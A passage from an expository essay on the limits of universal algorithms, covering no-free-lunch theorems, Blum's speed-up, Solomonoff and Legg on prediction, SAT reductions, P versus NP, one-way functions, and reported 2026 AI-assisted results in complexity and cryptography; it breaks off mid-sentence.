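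Later work found the exact condition for the theorem to hold. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that all methods do equally well if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different arrangement are equally probable. The class of non-decreasing functions fails this condition, because rearranging 0, 0, 1 as 1, 0, 0 gives a function outside the class. Few classes satisfy it. With three points and two values, 15 of 255 classes do, and with four points, only 31 of 65,535 do. Their *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* argues that the classes people meet in practice probably don't satisfy it either.

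The theorem also leaves out two things that matter for a universal algorithm. It counts queries rather than running time, which Wolpert and Macready place outside its scope, and it applies only to methods that learn about a problem by querying values. Suppose a solver could learn about 9,797 only by checking whether a given number from 2 to 98 divides it. One of these 97 candidates does, and if each is equally likely to be the one, every method needs 49 queries on average to find it. Fermat's method succeeds on its first try because it does arithmetic on 9,797 itself.

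The no free lunch theorem rules out a search method that beats the others on average without any assumptions about the function. It doesn't contradict the theorems of Levin and Hutter, which compare a universal algorithm with specialized ones, because the specialized algorithms also gain nothing on average when all functions are equally probable.

### What the solver has to assume

The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all functions. A uniform sample consists almost entirely of functions with no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, made this precise for classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to data. If $n$ labels from $C$ classes are random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier $p$ has an average loss of at least

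$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\left(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log(1/\delta) + c\right),$$

where $\ln C$ is the loss from pure guessing and $c$ is a small constant. Take a million random labels from two classes and a classifier with a complexity of 10,000 bits. Its loss can be only about 1% below that of guessing, and even that small gain comes from storing some of the labels in the program.

Real labels behave differently. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, arranged them as images, and trained networks designed for images on them. The networks compressed the labels, and the researchers proved useful limits on the networks' error on new data. Mingard and colleagues' *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) draws the same contrast for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Averaged over all such functions, a neural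 network does no better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen, but it beats chance on the simpler functions.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that showing that problems are not uniformly distributed does not tell anyone which algorithm to use, because the distribution might favour the wrong method just as easily as the right one. In his example, two scientists each choose among the same learning algorithms by testing them on held-out data. One picks the algorithm that did best and the other picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible functions, their choices perform equally well on new data. The usual preference for the first scientist's method depends on an assumption that, according to Wolpert, nobody has written down formally.

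Can experience supply the assumption? Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove that it can't do so alone. They take functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and suppose that somebody has seen $f(4) = 4$, $f(8) = 8$ and $f(11) = 11$. The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, so that $f(0) = 0$. But

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

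fits the same data and gives $f(0) = 9$. Altogether $19^{16}$ functions fit, and each of the 19 possible values of $f(0)$ comes from exactly $19^{15}$ of them. Remembering that simple rules worked on earlier problems doesn't help, because each earlier problem is then just another data point and the same count applies. Nor does evolution get round this. If a population starts with every possible function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

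Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) objects that the uniform distribution is itself an assumption that Wolpert needs to justify. The objection is fair against anyone who concludes that all algorithms really are equally good. It has less force against Wolpert's 2020 position, since he says he uses the uniform distribution as a tool and doesn't recommend believing in it. Either way, a solver that beats chance relies on assumptions, and the remaining dispute is over how strong they have to be.

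Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes a weak assumption, a prior over programs that gives more weight to shorter ones. Wolpert is right to reply that this is still a prior, but it is a very broad one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes it as assuming only that the world has some structure, without specifying which kind. But which programs are short depends on the reference machine, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior favours short descriptions in some language.

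A preference for simplicity also gives only limited help with search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, weighted each function by $2^{-K(f)}$ and found that some methods then beat others. But for every method, the average number of queries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points, because some simple functions are hard to search. One example is a needle in a haystack, a function that is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. On a million points, describing such a function takes about 20 bits plus a constant, compared with about a million bits for a typical function with values 0 and 1, but finding the needle still takes about 500,000 queries on average. The general bound is weak in practice. For a search method 100 bits long, the constant of proportionality may be as small as $2^{-100}$,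 in which case the theorem guarantees only that searching $2^{100}$ points takes at least one query on average.

A 2026 result gives an exchange rate between assumptions and search. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studies the search for a program that generates a given sequence $s$ of length $N$, when the searcher learns about each candidate only from its score, meaning how much of the sequence it reproduces. Universal search works this way. Silva proves, under stated conditions, that in the worst case

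$$K(\text{structure}) + \log_2(\text{search}) \ge \frac{\log_2(d-1)}{\log_2 d}\,K(s) - O(\log N),$$

where "structure" is the knowledge built into the search, "search" is the number of candidates still to score, and $d$ is the number of options for each open choice in the program. The fraction is 0.995 in Silva's main case. One condition is that a candidate scores only if it reproduces the sequence exactly. Another is that just one program generates the sequence, and that describing it takes as many bits as picking a candidate from the whole search space.

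If we ignore small corrections, a searcher with 60 bits of built-in knowledge still has about $2^{40}$ (a trillion) candidates for a sequence with a complexity of 100 bits. With no built-in knowledge, the number approaches $2^{100}$, which is also the multiplier in Levin's bound for a 100-bit program. So if Levin is right that a cleverer universal method could have a much smaller constant, that method will have to use more than scores on problems of this kind.

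Silva gives an example where using more than the score is easy. The target is a sequence that hides $k$ binary digits, and any candidate with a wrong digit scores zero. For 20 digits, a search by score needs about 524,000 queries on average. A solver that looks at the first term of the sequence can work out all the digits with a few steps of arithmetic for each. Silva also proves that the method his system uses for this kind of inference misses almost all targets of certain kinds.

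### Problems with no fastest algorithm

Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem directly limits the constant-factor claim. As Levin states it, there is a solvable yes-or-no problem such that for any algorithm that solves it in time $t(x)$, another solves it in time $O(\log t(x))$. Repeating the step gives a third algorithm that takes about $\log \log t(x)$, and so on without end. Any computable function that grows without limit, however slowly, can replace the logarithm.

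The proof builds the problem by diagonalization with time limits. Let $T(1) = 2$ and $T(n+1) = 2^{T(n)}$, so the first values are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and a number with 19,729 digits. For each input $x$, the construction runs every program numbered $i < x$ for at most $T(x-i)$ steps. Among the programs that finish in time, it takes the lowest-numbered one that it has not already contradicted and makes the correct answer for $x$ differ from that program's output. The construction never contradicts a program $i$ that solves the whole problem, so such a program must exceed $T(x-i)$ steps on all but finitely many inputs $x$.

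A program can beat program $i$ by storing a finite table of every contradiction that the construction ever makes to programs numbered below some $k$ larger than $i$. It then only has to simulate programs numbered $k$ and above, whose limits are at most $T(x-k)$. Lowering the argument of $T$ by one replaces its value with the logarithm of that value, so a large enough $k$ gives the promised gain even after overheads. The faster programs are longer because their tables are longer. No algorithm can produce the whole series of these programs, because none can compute when the last contradiction to an early program has happened.

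On such a problem, no algorithm stays within a constant factor of all the others. Letting the constant differ from one specialist to the next doesn't help, because for any universal algorithm that solved the problem, there would be another algorithm that needs only the logarithm of its time. The constant-factor claim is therefore false for solvable problems in general. Hutter's theorem still holds because it covers only specialists that come with a proof.

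Levin's theorem is consistent with Blum's because it covers only problems with a fast checker. It rules out an endless speed-up of Blum's kind for those problems, including factoring, on instances that have an answer. There may be no problem people care about that allows such a speed-up. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) points out that Blum's problem is artificial, and its authors knew of no unconditional result of this form for a natural class of problems.

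### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Many tasks have no checker that a solver could use in advance. Someone who forecasts the next term of a sequence learns whether the guess was right only when the term arrives. Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method for such tasks in 1964. It considers every program whose output begins with the bits $x$ seen so far, and gives a program of length $\ell(p)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$:

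$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum counts each program only up to the point where it has printed $x$. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then $M(x1)/M(x)$.

A mixture of two predictors shows how this works. The first has weight 1/4 and assigns probability 1 to every bit being 1. The second has weight 3/4 and treats each bit as a fair coin toss. After ten ones in a row, the second predictor has given the data a probability of 1/1,024, so the first predictor's weight rises to $1{,}024/1{,}027$, or 99.7%. The mixture then gives a 99.9% probability that the next bit is 1.

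A predictor's loss at each step is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A mixture gives any sequence at least $w$ times the probability that a member with weight $w$ gives it, so its total loss exceeds that member's by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits. In the example, the excess is at most 2 bits, however long the run of ones continues. In Solomonoff's mixture, a predictor with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, so the total excess is at most about 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Program length is a much greater handicap for a solver with limited time, because universal search can take $2^{1000}$ times as long as a 1,000-bit specialist.

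No algorithm can carry out Solomonoff's method. Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963. Given any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step and never learns to predict it. Any method that learns all computable sequences must therefore be incomputable.

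Some researchers treat the method as a standard that real systems should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable approximation loses universality, the one property that made the original special. He adds that any prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of reference machine and time limits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) quantifies a related worry. An approximation can be within $\eta$ of the ideal on average, in a standard measure of the distance between distributions, and still have a total error of order $\eta \cdot 2^{K}$ on some source of complexity $K$. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $K = 30$ bits, that error is about a million. Such a source has a weight of only about $2^{-30}$, so it barely affects the average.

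Ebtekar and colleagues defend the ideal as an explanation of what learning can achieve. They give the reference machine access to all the information an observer already has, and prove that another predictor, even a specialized one, can then do much better only if its code contains extra information about the data. But the result assumes unlimited computing time, so it doesn't show what a fast predictor can do.

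### Why a powerful predictor cannot be short

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short, computable program can learn all reasonably simple sequences and miss only very complicated ones, a possibility that Putnam's argument had left open.

Legg says that a predictor learns a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Let $C_n$ be the set of computable sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most $n$ bits. His theorem is that any computable predictor $p$ that learns every sequence in $C_n$ satisfies

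$$K(p) > n - c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends only on the reference machine.

The proof uses a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what a predictor $p$ predicts. For example, if $p$ predicts 0 at first and then always repeats the last bit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and $p$ is wrong every time. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of $p$ and a few instructions to run it and flip its output, so the sequence is at most $c$ bits more complex than $p$. If $p$ learns every sequence in $C_n$, this one must lie outside $C_n$, so its complexity is above $n$ and the complexity of $p$ is above $n - c$.

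This bound is nearly exact, because Legg also constructs a predictor that learns all of $C_n$ and is only slightly longer than $n$ bits. It stores the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits until that many have printed enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol from one whose output matches the data. For $n = 1{,}000$, the stored number takes about 1,021 bits.

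Of these theorems, Legg's is the most damaging to hopes for a short, powerful algorithm. The sequence that defeats a short predictor is itself simple, so the standard reply to no free lunch, that real problems are simple, doesn't answer Legg's theorem. Faster computers and more observations of the sequence don't help, since Legg already allows the predictor unlimited computation and observations. The result also holds when complexity includes running time, so a predictor that is both short and fast fails forever on some sequence that is about as short to describe and as fast to generate.

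One of two ways round the theorem is to accept a very slow predictor. Legg shows that a single short program learns every sequence for which some program prints the first $n$ symbols in fewer than $2^n$ steps, once $n$ is large enough. After $n$ symbols, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and predicts with the first one that fits. It can learn sequences far more complex than itself, and the time limit is long enough that it should cover nearly anything a physical process could produce. But after 100 symbols, one prediction takes about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps, or $2 \times 10^{44}$ years at a billion steps a second. Levin's universal search similarly trades speed for generality.

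The other way is to let the predictor become long by learning from outside data. Legg's theorem concerns the complete predictor, including everything stored in it, so a short learning program that has absorbed a large library is a complex predictor. The theorem therefore permits a short program to produce powerful predictors, as long as it has a rich source of information to learn from.

The theorem also does not show that a short, fast predictor would fail on anything people need to predict. The sequence in the proof is constructed to make one particular predictor fail, and there is no obvious reason to expect that sequence in nature.

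Legg also proves a limit on how anyone could confirm that a predictor is powerful. For any consistent formal system, there is a number $m$ such that, for every $n$ above $m$, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all of $C_n$. Otherwise a program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proved to do so. If $n$ is a million, the program needs only some fixed code and about 30 bits to specify $n$, yet it would print a predictor with a complexity of about a million bits, which contradicts the definition of complexity. Legg estimates that $m$ is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. Above that level, trials are the only evidence available, and he concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

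| Theorem | Version ruled out | Version untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | One algorithm answers every well-posed question | The eventual claim, which covers only solvable problems |
| No free lunch | One search method needs fewer queries on average than the rest, with no assumptions about the function | All four claims, for solvers that can examine the problem itself or assume some structure in it |
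| Silva's conservation law | A search that sees only scores, with little built-in knowledge, is fast in the worst case | Fast methods that infer structure from the data |
| Blum's speed-up theorem | The constant-factor claim for all solvable problems | The constant-factor claim for problems with a fast checker, or against specialists with proofs |
| Putnam's diagonal argument | One computable predictor learns every computable sequence | Computable predictors for narrower classes, and Solomonoff's method as an incomputable ideal |
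| Legg's theorem | A short computable predictor learns every sequence up to a much higher complexity | A short, slow predictor for sequences computable within a time limit, and a short learning program that draws on outside data |

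## Whether every checkable problem can be solved quickly

The theorems of Turing, Blum and Legg leave open the polynomial claim that one algorithm can quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, retold in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Kurt Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length $n$ in about $n$ or $n^2$ steps, it could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions entirely. Checking a formal proof is mechanical, so finding one of a given length is a checkable problem, as factoring is.

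In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found checkable problems with a special property: a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all checkable problems.

### From factoring to satisfiability

The best known of these problems is satisfiability, or SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. The task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition on a list is met. A condition can involve any number of variables and consists of one or more alternatives, such as "$a$ is true or $b$ is false", at least one of which must hold.

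A reduction is a fast translation of one problem's instances into another's, such that a solution of the translated instance gives a solution of the original. Take the task of splitting 6 into two factors of two binary digits each. Write the factors as $2a_1 + a_0$ and $2b_1 + b_0$, where each letter is 0 or 1. Their product is

$$4a_1b_1 + 2(a_1b_0 + a_0b_1) + a_0b_0,$$

and 6 is 110 in binary. The last digit is 0, so $a_0b_0 = 0$. The middle digit is 1, so exactly one of $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$ is 1. Nothing carries over, so the first digit requires $a_1b_1 = 1$. If we give the three remaining products the names $u$, $v$ and $w$, and read 1 as "true", these requirements become SAT conditions.

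| Requirement | Conditions |
|---|---|
| $a_0b_0 = 0$ | (not $a_0$ or not $b_0$) |
| $u = a_1b_0$ | (not $a_1$ or not $b_0$ or $u$), ($a_1$ or not $u$), ($b_0$ or not $u$) |
| $v = a_0b_1$ | (not $a_0$ or not $b_1$ or $v$), ($a_0$ or not $v$), ($b_1$ or not $v$) |
| $w = a_1b_1$ | (not $a_1$ or not $b_1$ or $w$), ($a_1$ or not $w$), ($b_1$ or not $w$) |
| exactly one of $u$, $v$ is 1 | ($u$ or $v$), (not $u$ or not $v$) |
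| $w = 1$ | ($w$) |

Only two assignments of the seven variables meet all 13 conditions, and they give 2 × 3 and 3 × 2. For 7, which is 111 in binary, the last digit forces $a_0 = b_0 = 1$. The middle digit then allows only one of $a_1$ and $b_1$ to be 1, but the first digit is 1 only if both are. No assignment works, as expected, because 7 is prime.

For RSA-896, the same recipe adds up 448 × 448 = 200,704 single-digit products, which comes to a few million conditions. A short program can write them all out in seconds, but solving them is much harder.

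Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, defines a reduction from problem $A$ to problem $B$ by three fast algorithms $r$, $p$ and $s$ such that

$$A(x, p(y)) \Leftrightarrow B(r(x), y), \qquad A(x, y) \Leftrightarrow B(r(x), s(y)).$$

Here $A(x,y)$ means that $y$ is a correct answer to instance $x$. In the example, $r$ turns the number into conditions, $p$ extracts the factors from a satisfying assignment, and $s$ turns a pair of factors into an assignment.

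The recipe works for any problem whose checker runs for a polynomial number of steps, not just factoring, because such a checker performs a polynomial number of elementary operations on bits. It gives the result of each operation its own variable, adds a few conditions that tie that variable to the operation's inputs, and adds a last condition that the checker's verdict is "correct". Some assignment satisfies all the conditions exactly when a correct answer exists. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. SAT and 3-SAT are NP-complete, as are thousands of other problems, including timetabling and the three-colouring problem in Levin's question about a perfect algorithm.

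A fast SAT algorithm would therefore be a universal solver for this whole class. The user writes a checker, a translator turns the checker and the instance into conditions, and the SAT algorithm solves them. The translation can increase the running time. If it turns an instance of size $n$ into $n^2$ conditions, and the SAT algorithm takes $m^3$ steps on $m$ conditions, solving them takes $n^6$ steps, which is still polynomial but grows much faster than $n^3$.

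Factoring reduces to SAT, but nobody has found a reduction in the other direction, and there is reason to doubt that one exists. A number's prime factors can prove either a "yes" or a "no" answer to whether it has a factor below $k$. Nobody knows of comparably short proofs that a list of SAT conditions has no solution. If SAT reduced to factoring, short proofs of "no" answers would have to exist for every problem in NP.

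### Universal search if P equals NP

A fast yes-or-no algorithm for SAT can also find solutions. We first ask whether the conditions have a solution. If they do, we set the first variable to "true" and ask again. If the answer is now "no", that variable must be "false". We fix its value and do the same for each remaining variable, so finding a full assignment for seven variables takes eight questions.

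So if P = NP, some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, say $n^c$ steps including the final check. Let $l$ be its length in bits. Universal search, which shares its time among all programs according to their length, then needs fewer than

$$4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot n^{c}$$

steps on every instance that has a solution. The exponent is the same as the program's own. In other words, if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the answers to every checkable problem, and it has been available since 1973. Even a proof of P = NP that gave no hint of the fast program would turn universal search into a proven polynomial-time method.

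The multiplier $2^l$ would still make the algorithm useless in practice, and it would never stop on instances that have no solution. Someone who knew $l$ and $c$ could stop it after $4 \cdot 2^l \cdot n^c$ steps and answer "no", but a proof that a fast program exists need not give either number. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha, quoted in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), similarly says that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

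### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP means only that no algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case. Under the still stronger SETH, the best possible time approaches the roughly $2^n$ steps needed to try every assignment as the conditions get longer.

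Both are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, in 14 million tokens (fragments of words) of output. The algorithm makes no random choices, and it counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than finding out whether there is one. Anthropic states the running time as

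$$2^{o(n)},$$

where $o(n)$ stands for an exponent that becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. Whatever $\delta$ a defender of the hypothesis names, the algorithm takes fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps once $n$ is large enough.

That still allows running times far above polynomial, such as $2^{n/\log_2 n}$. At 1,024 variables, this is about $2^{102}$, compared with $2^{1024}$ for trying everything. At about a million variables, it is $2^{52{,}429}$, while $n^3$ is only $2^{60}$. The refutation is therefore compatible with P ≠ NP. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly separates the refutation from the question of whether P = NP.

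It also doesn't help with any SAT instance that a computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses OpenAI's parameters to calculate the instance size at which the algorithm begins to do something other than exhaustive search. In the version that attains the main bound, this happens at $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, or about $10^{39{,}456}$. A simpler version in the main text needs $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Anthropic's threshold is lower, but an instance of that size is also too large to store.

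OpenAI's refutation of ETH mainly affects theory. Over 27 years, researchers had proved many results of the form "if ETH holds, this problem needs at least so much time". The proofs are still valid, but their premise is false, so the lower bounds no longer follow. In cryptography, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, mentions slightly subexponential attacks, based on the refutation, against certain encryption schemes.

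### Two more hypotheses, about easier problems

Reductions also connect problems that already have polynomial algorithms, where the question is how large the exponent must be. Two problems are central to these reductions. One is all-pairs shortest paths, which means finding the shortest distance between every two places on a road map. The standard method takes each of the $n$ places in turn as a possible stopover and checks, for all $n^2$ pairs, whether going through it is shorter. This takes about $n^3$ steps, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. The other problem is 3SUM, with its exponent of 2.

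Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They improved 3SUM slightly and lowered the shortest-paths exponent to 2.9995, but neither improvement makes much difference in practice. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gave a shorter argument the same month.

The faster shortest-paths algorithm speeds up another problem only if that problem reduces to shortest paths. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams had proved that if shortest paths or any of several other problems, such as finding a triangle of negative total length in a network, has an algorithm with an exponent below 3, then they all do. All of these problems now have such algorithms. In other cases the reduction is known only in the opposite direction. Researchers had shown that a faster way to compute the edit distance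 between two trees would yield a faster shortest-paths algorithm. That result used to be a reason to think the tree problem needs cubic time. It no longer is, but it doesn't provide a faster algorithm for trees either.

These results have no direct bearing on P versus NP, since the problems were always in P. But they affect how much weight to give the usual argument for P ≠ NP, that many able people have looked for a fast algorithm and found none. The same argument supported ETH, SETH and the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths, and all four failed within a month. The failures were narrow, however, because lowering an exponent by 0.0005 is far from reducing exponential time to polynomial time.

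### A lower bound in algebra

A result on the other side came a month later. In 1979 Leslie Valiant had proposed an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which concerns computing polynomials using only additions and multiplications. His central example compares two functions of an $n \times n$ table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, both are sums of the same $n!$ products and differ only in the signs. The minus signs allow a great deal of cancellation, so about $n^3$ operations are enough to compute the determinant. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly $2^n$. Valiant conjectured that the permanent can't be computed in a polynomial number of operations, which is usually written VP ≠ VNP.

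Anthropic and OpenAI both proved the conjecture on 23 November 2026. According to 新智元, Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of computer-checked proof, and OpenAI's followed less than four hours later. As Aaronson reports them, the two bounds say that the permanent needs at least

$$\exp\!\left(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \exp\!\left(\Omega(\log^{5/4} n)\right)$$

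operations respectively, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. Either expression eventually exceeds every power of $n$, but "eventually" matters here just as it does for galactic algorithms. If the hidden constant were 1, Anthropic's bound would overtake $n^3$ when the natural logarithm of $n$ passes 27, at tables with about 530 billion rows.

The proof that VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether P ≠ NP. An ordinary program can read the individual digits of a number and act differently depending on whether a digit is 0 or 1. An algebraic circuit can't, so a lower bound for algebraic circuits doesn't carry over to programs. The known implication runs the other way. Peter Bürgisser proved in 2000 that, given the generalized Riemann hypothesis, VP = VNP would provide small circuits for every problem in NP. Levent Alpöge released a proof of that hypothesis, found with Anthropic's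 models, on 20 November, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The new theorem therefore rules out one way in which NP problems could have turned out easy, but others remain. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) cites two British researchers: Tom Gur, who considers the advance far beyond previous techniques, and Varun Kanade, who says that P versus NP will still need new methods.

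### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was open when Basu and Sabin wrote about it on 28 November 2026, and no proof either way had appeared by early December.

Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% (odds of 32 to 1) to 95% (19 to 1) when ETH was disproved, then raised it to 96% (24 to 1) after VP ≠ VNP was proved. The initial drop is smaller than one might expect, because P = NP would imply that ETH is false. Someone who started at 97% and thought ETH had only a 10% chance of being false if P ≠ NP should have dropped to about 76%. A drop to 95% fits someone who already thought ETH was more likely false than true. It could also fit someone who considered the algorithm that disproved ETH. That algorithm barely beats exponential time, and only on inputs too large for any computer to hold, so it isn't what one would most naturally expect to find first if P = NP.

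A day after giving these figures, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". His reason was a run of lower bounds he had never expected to see, including the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. His judgement that a proof is close could be wrong even if P ≠ NP is true.

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that the usual way of proving a function hard cannot succeed if strong encryption exists. Such a proof finds a property that most functions have, that no easily computed function has, and that a program can test quickly. That program could then break encryption by telling scrambled data from truly random data. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs end in diagonalization, the step used in the halting theorem, and Aaronson expects this is how they avoid this obstacle.

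### Cryptography as a standing test

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. More exactly, if any polynomial-time algorithm is given $f(x)$ for a random $x$ of length $n$, its probability of finding an input with the same output shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$. Multiplying two random primes of equal length is the standard candidate. Checking a proposed input takes one evaluation of $f$, so inverting $f$ is a checkable problem, and if P = NP, one-way functions do not exist.

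Even if P ≠ NP, secure cryptography may be impossible. Aaronson (2026) stresses in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary for it but not sufficient, and points to the five possible worlds that Impagliazzo described in 1995. These worlds form a useful scale for judging universal solvers.

| World | What is true there | What fast algorithms could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Solve every checkable problem |
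| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but hard instances are hard to come across | Solve nearly all instances that any fast process generates |
| Pessiland | Some problems are hard on typical instances, but one-way functions don't exist | Solve nearly all puzzles whose makers generated them along with the answers |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, public-key encryption doesn't | Break encryption between strangers, but not encryption with a shared secret key |
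| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Break neither |

Someone with a universal solver for typical instances would live in one of the first two worlds. They could read encrypted traffic and forge signatures, and they could easily prove it, since anyone can make a fresh instance, keep the answer secret, and ask them to solve it. In this sense, every encrypted payment is a small test of whether anyone has such a solver. Decades of these tests provide uneven evidence, however. A general solver should break unrelated schemes together, because it would not depend on the special structure of any of them. A break in a single scheme may show only that its design had a weakness.

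### Learning and one-way functions

The same test applies to prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which weighs all programs that fit the data, can't run on any computer. A version that considers only programs with a polynomial time limit could run in principle. In 1990, Impagliazzo and Levin linked whether it could run fast to whether one-way functions exist.

It is easy to compute a function that reads random bits as a program, runs the program for a limited time, and prints the beginning of its output. If no one-way functions exist, a fast algorithm can invert this function on typical outputs, choosing almost evenly among all the random bits that produce the same output. Given the data seen so far, the algorithm returns a program that produces them, and it returns shorter programs more often, in the proportions Solomonoff's predictor uses. Running that program a little further gives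 a continuation, and repeating the draw gives estimates of how probable each continuation is. The result is a fast approximation to Solomonoff's predictor.

An inverter that works on typical outputs can still fail on some outputs, though. If it fails on one draw in a million, it could fail every time on the output of a particular 30-bit program, because that program comes up only about once in a billion draws.

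If one-way functions exist, fast universal prediction is impossible. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved in 1999 that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the generator takes 10,000 bits to write down and turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and seed together describe the whole sequence in 10,256 bits, so the ideal predictor loses little more than that. Any fast predictor loses about a million bits, because it can do no better than guess.

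Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$ and $t$ is a fixed polynomial such as $2n$. In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average. This means that for some polynomial $q$, every fast algorithm gets $K^t(x)$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/q(n)$ of the strings of each large enough length.

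One half of the proof is short. Every string of $n$ bits has a program of at most $n + c$ bits that simply contains it. Define $f$ to take a length $\ell$ and a program of $\ell$ bits, run the program for $t(n)$ steps, and return $\ell$ together with the output. Anyone who could invert $f$ could compute $K^t(x)$ by trying $\ell = 1, 2, 3$ and so on until the inverter came back with a program for $x$. What if the inverter sometimes fails? A random choice of $\ell$ and then of a program hits the shortest program for $x$ with probability at least

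$$\frac{1}{n+c} \cdot 2^{-(n+c)},$$

while $x$ itself has probability $2^{-n}$ among random strings. Failures can therefore be at most $(n+c) \cdot 2^c$ times as common on random strings as on outputs of $f$, which a good enough inverter can absorb. So if $K^t$ is hard to compute in the stated sense, $f$ is hard to invert. It is at first only weakly one-way, but a standard construction that uses many copies of $f$ makes it fully so.

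Finding the shortest fast explanation of some data is close to what many people would want from a universal learner. By the theorem, an algorithm that did this reliably for random strings would break most cryptography. But random strings are unusual data to explain, and a learner could do well on weather or text without coming close to breaking a code.

### The attacks of 2026, public and rumoured

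In late July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which for a 128-bit scheme would mean $2^{64}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, while the model took 60 hours and about \$100,000 of computing. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quotes part of the model's instructions, which asked for "proper research to find genuinely hard findings". Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

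The second public result concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions on which several encryption standards rest. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems. CIRG gives its running time, up to polynomial factors, as

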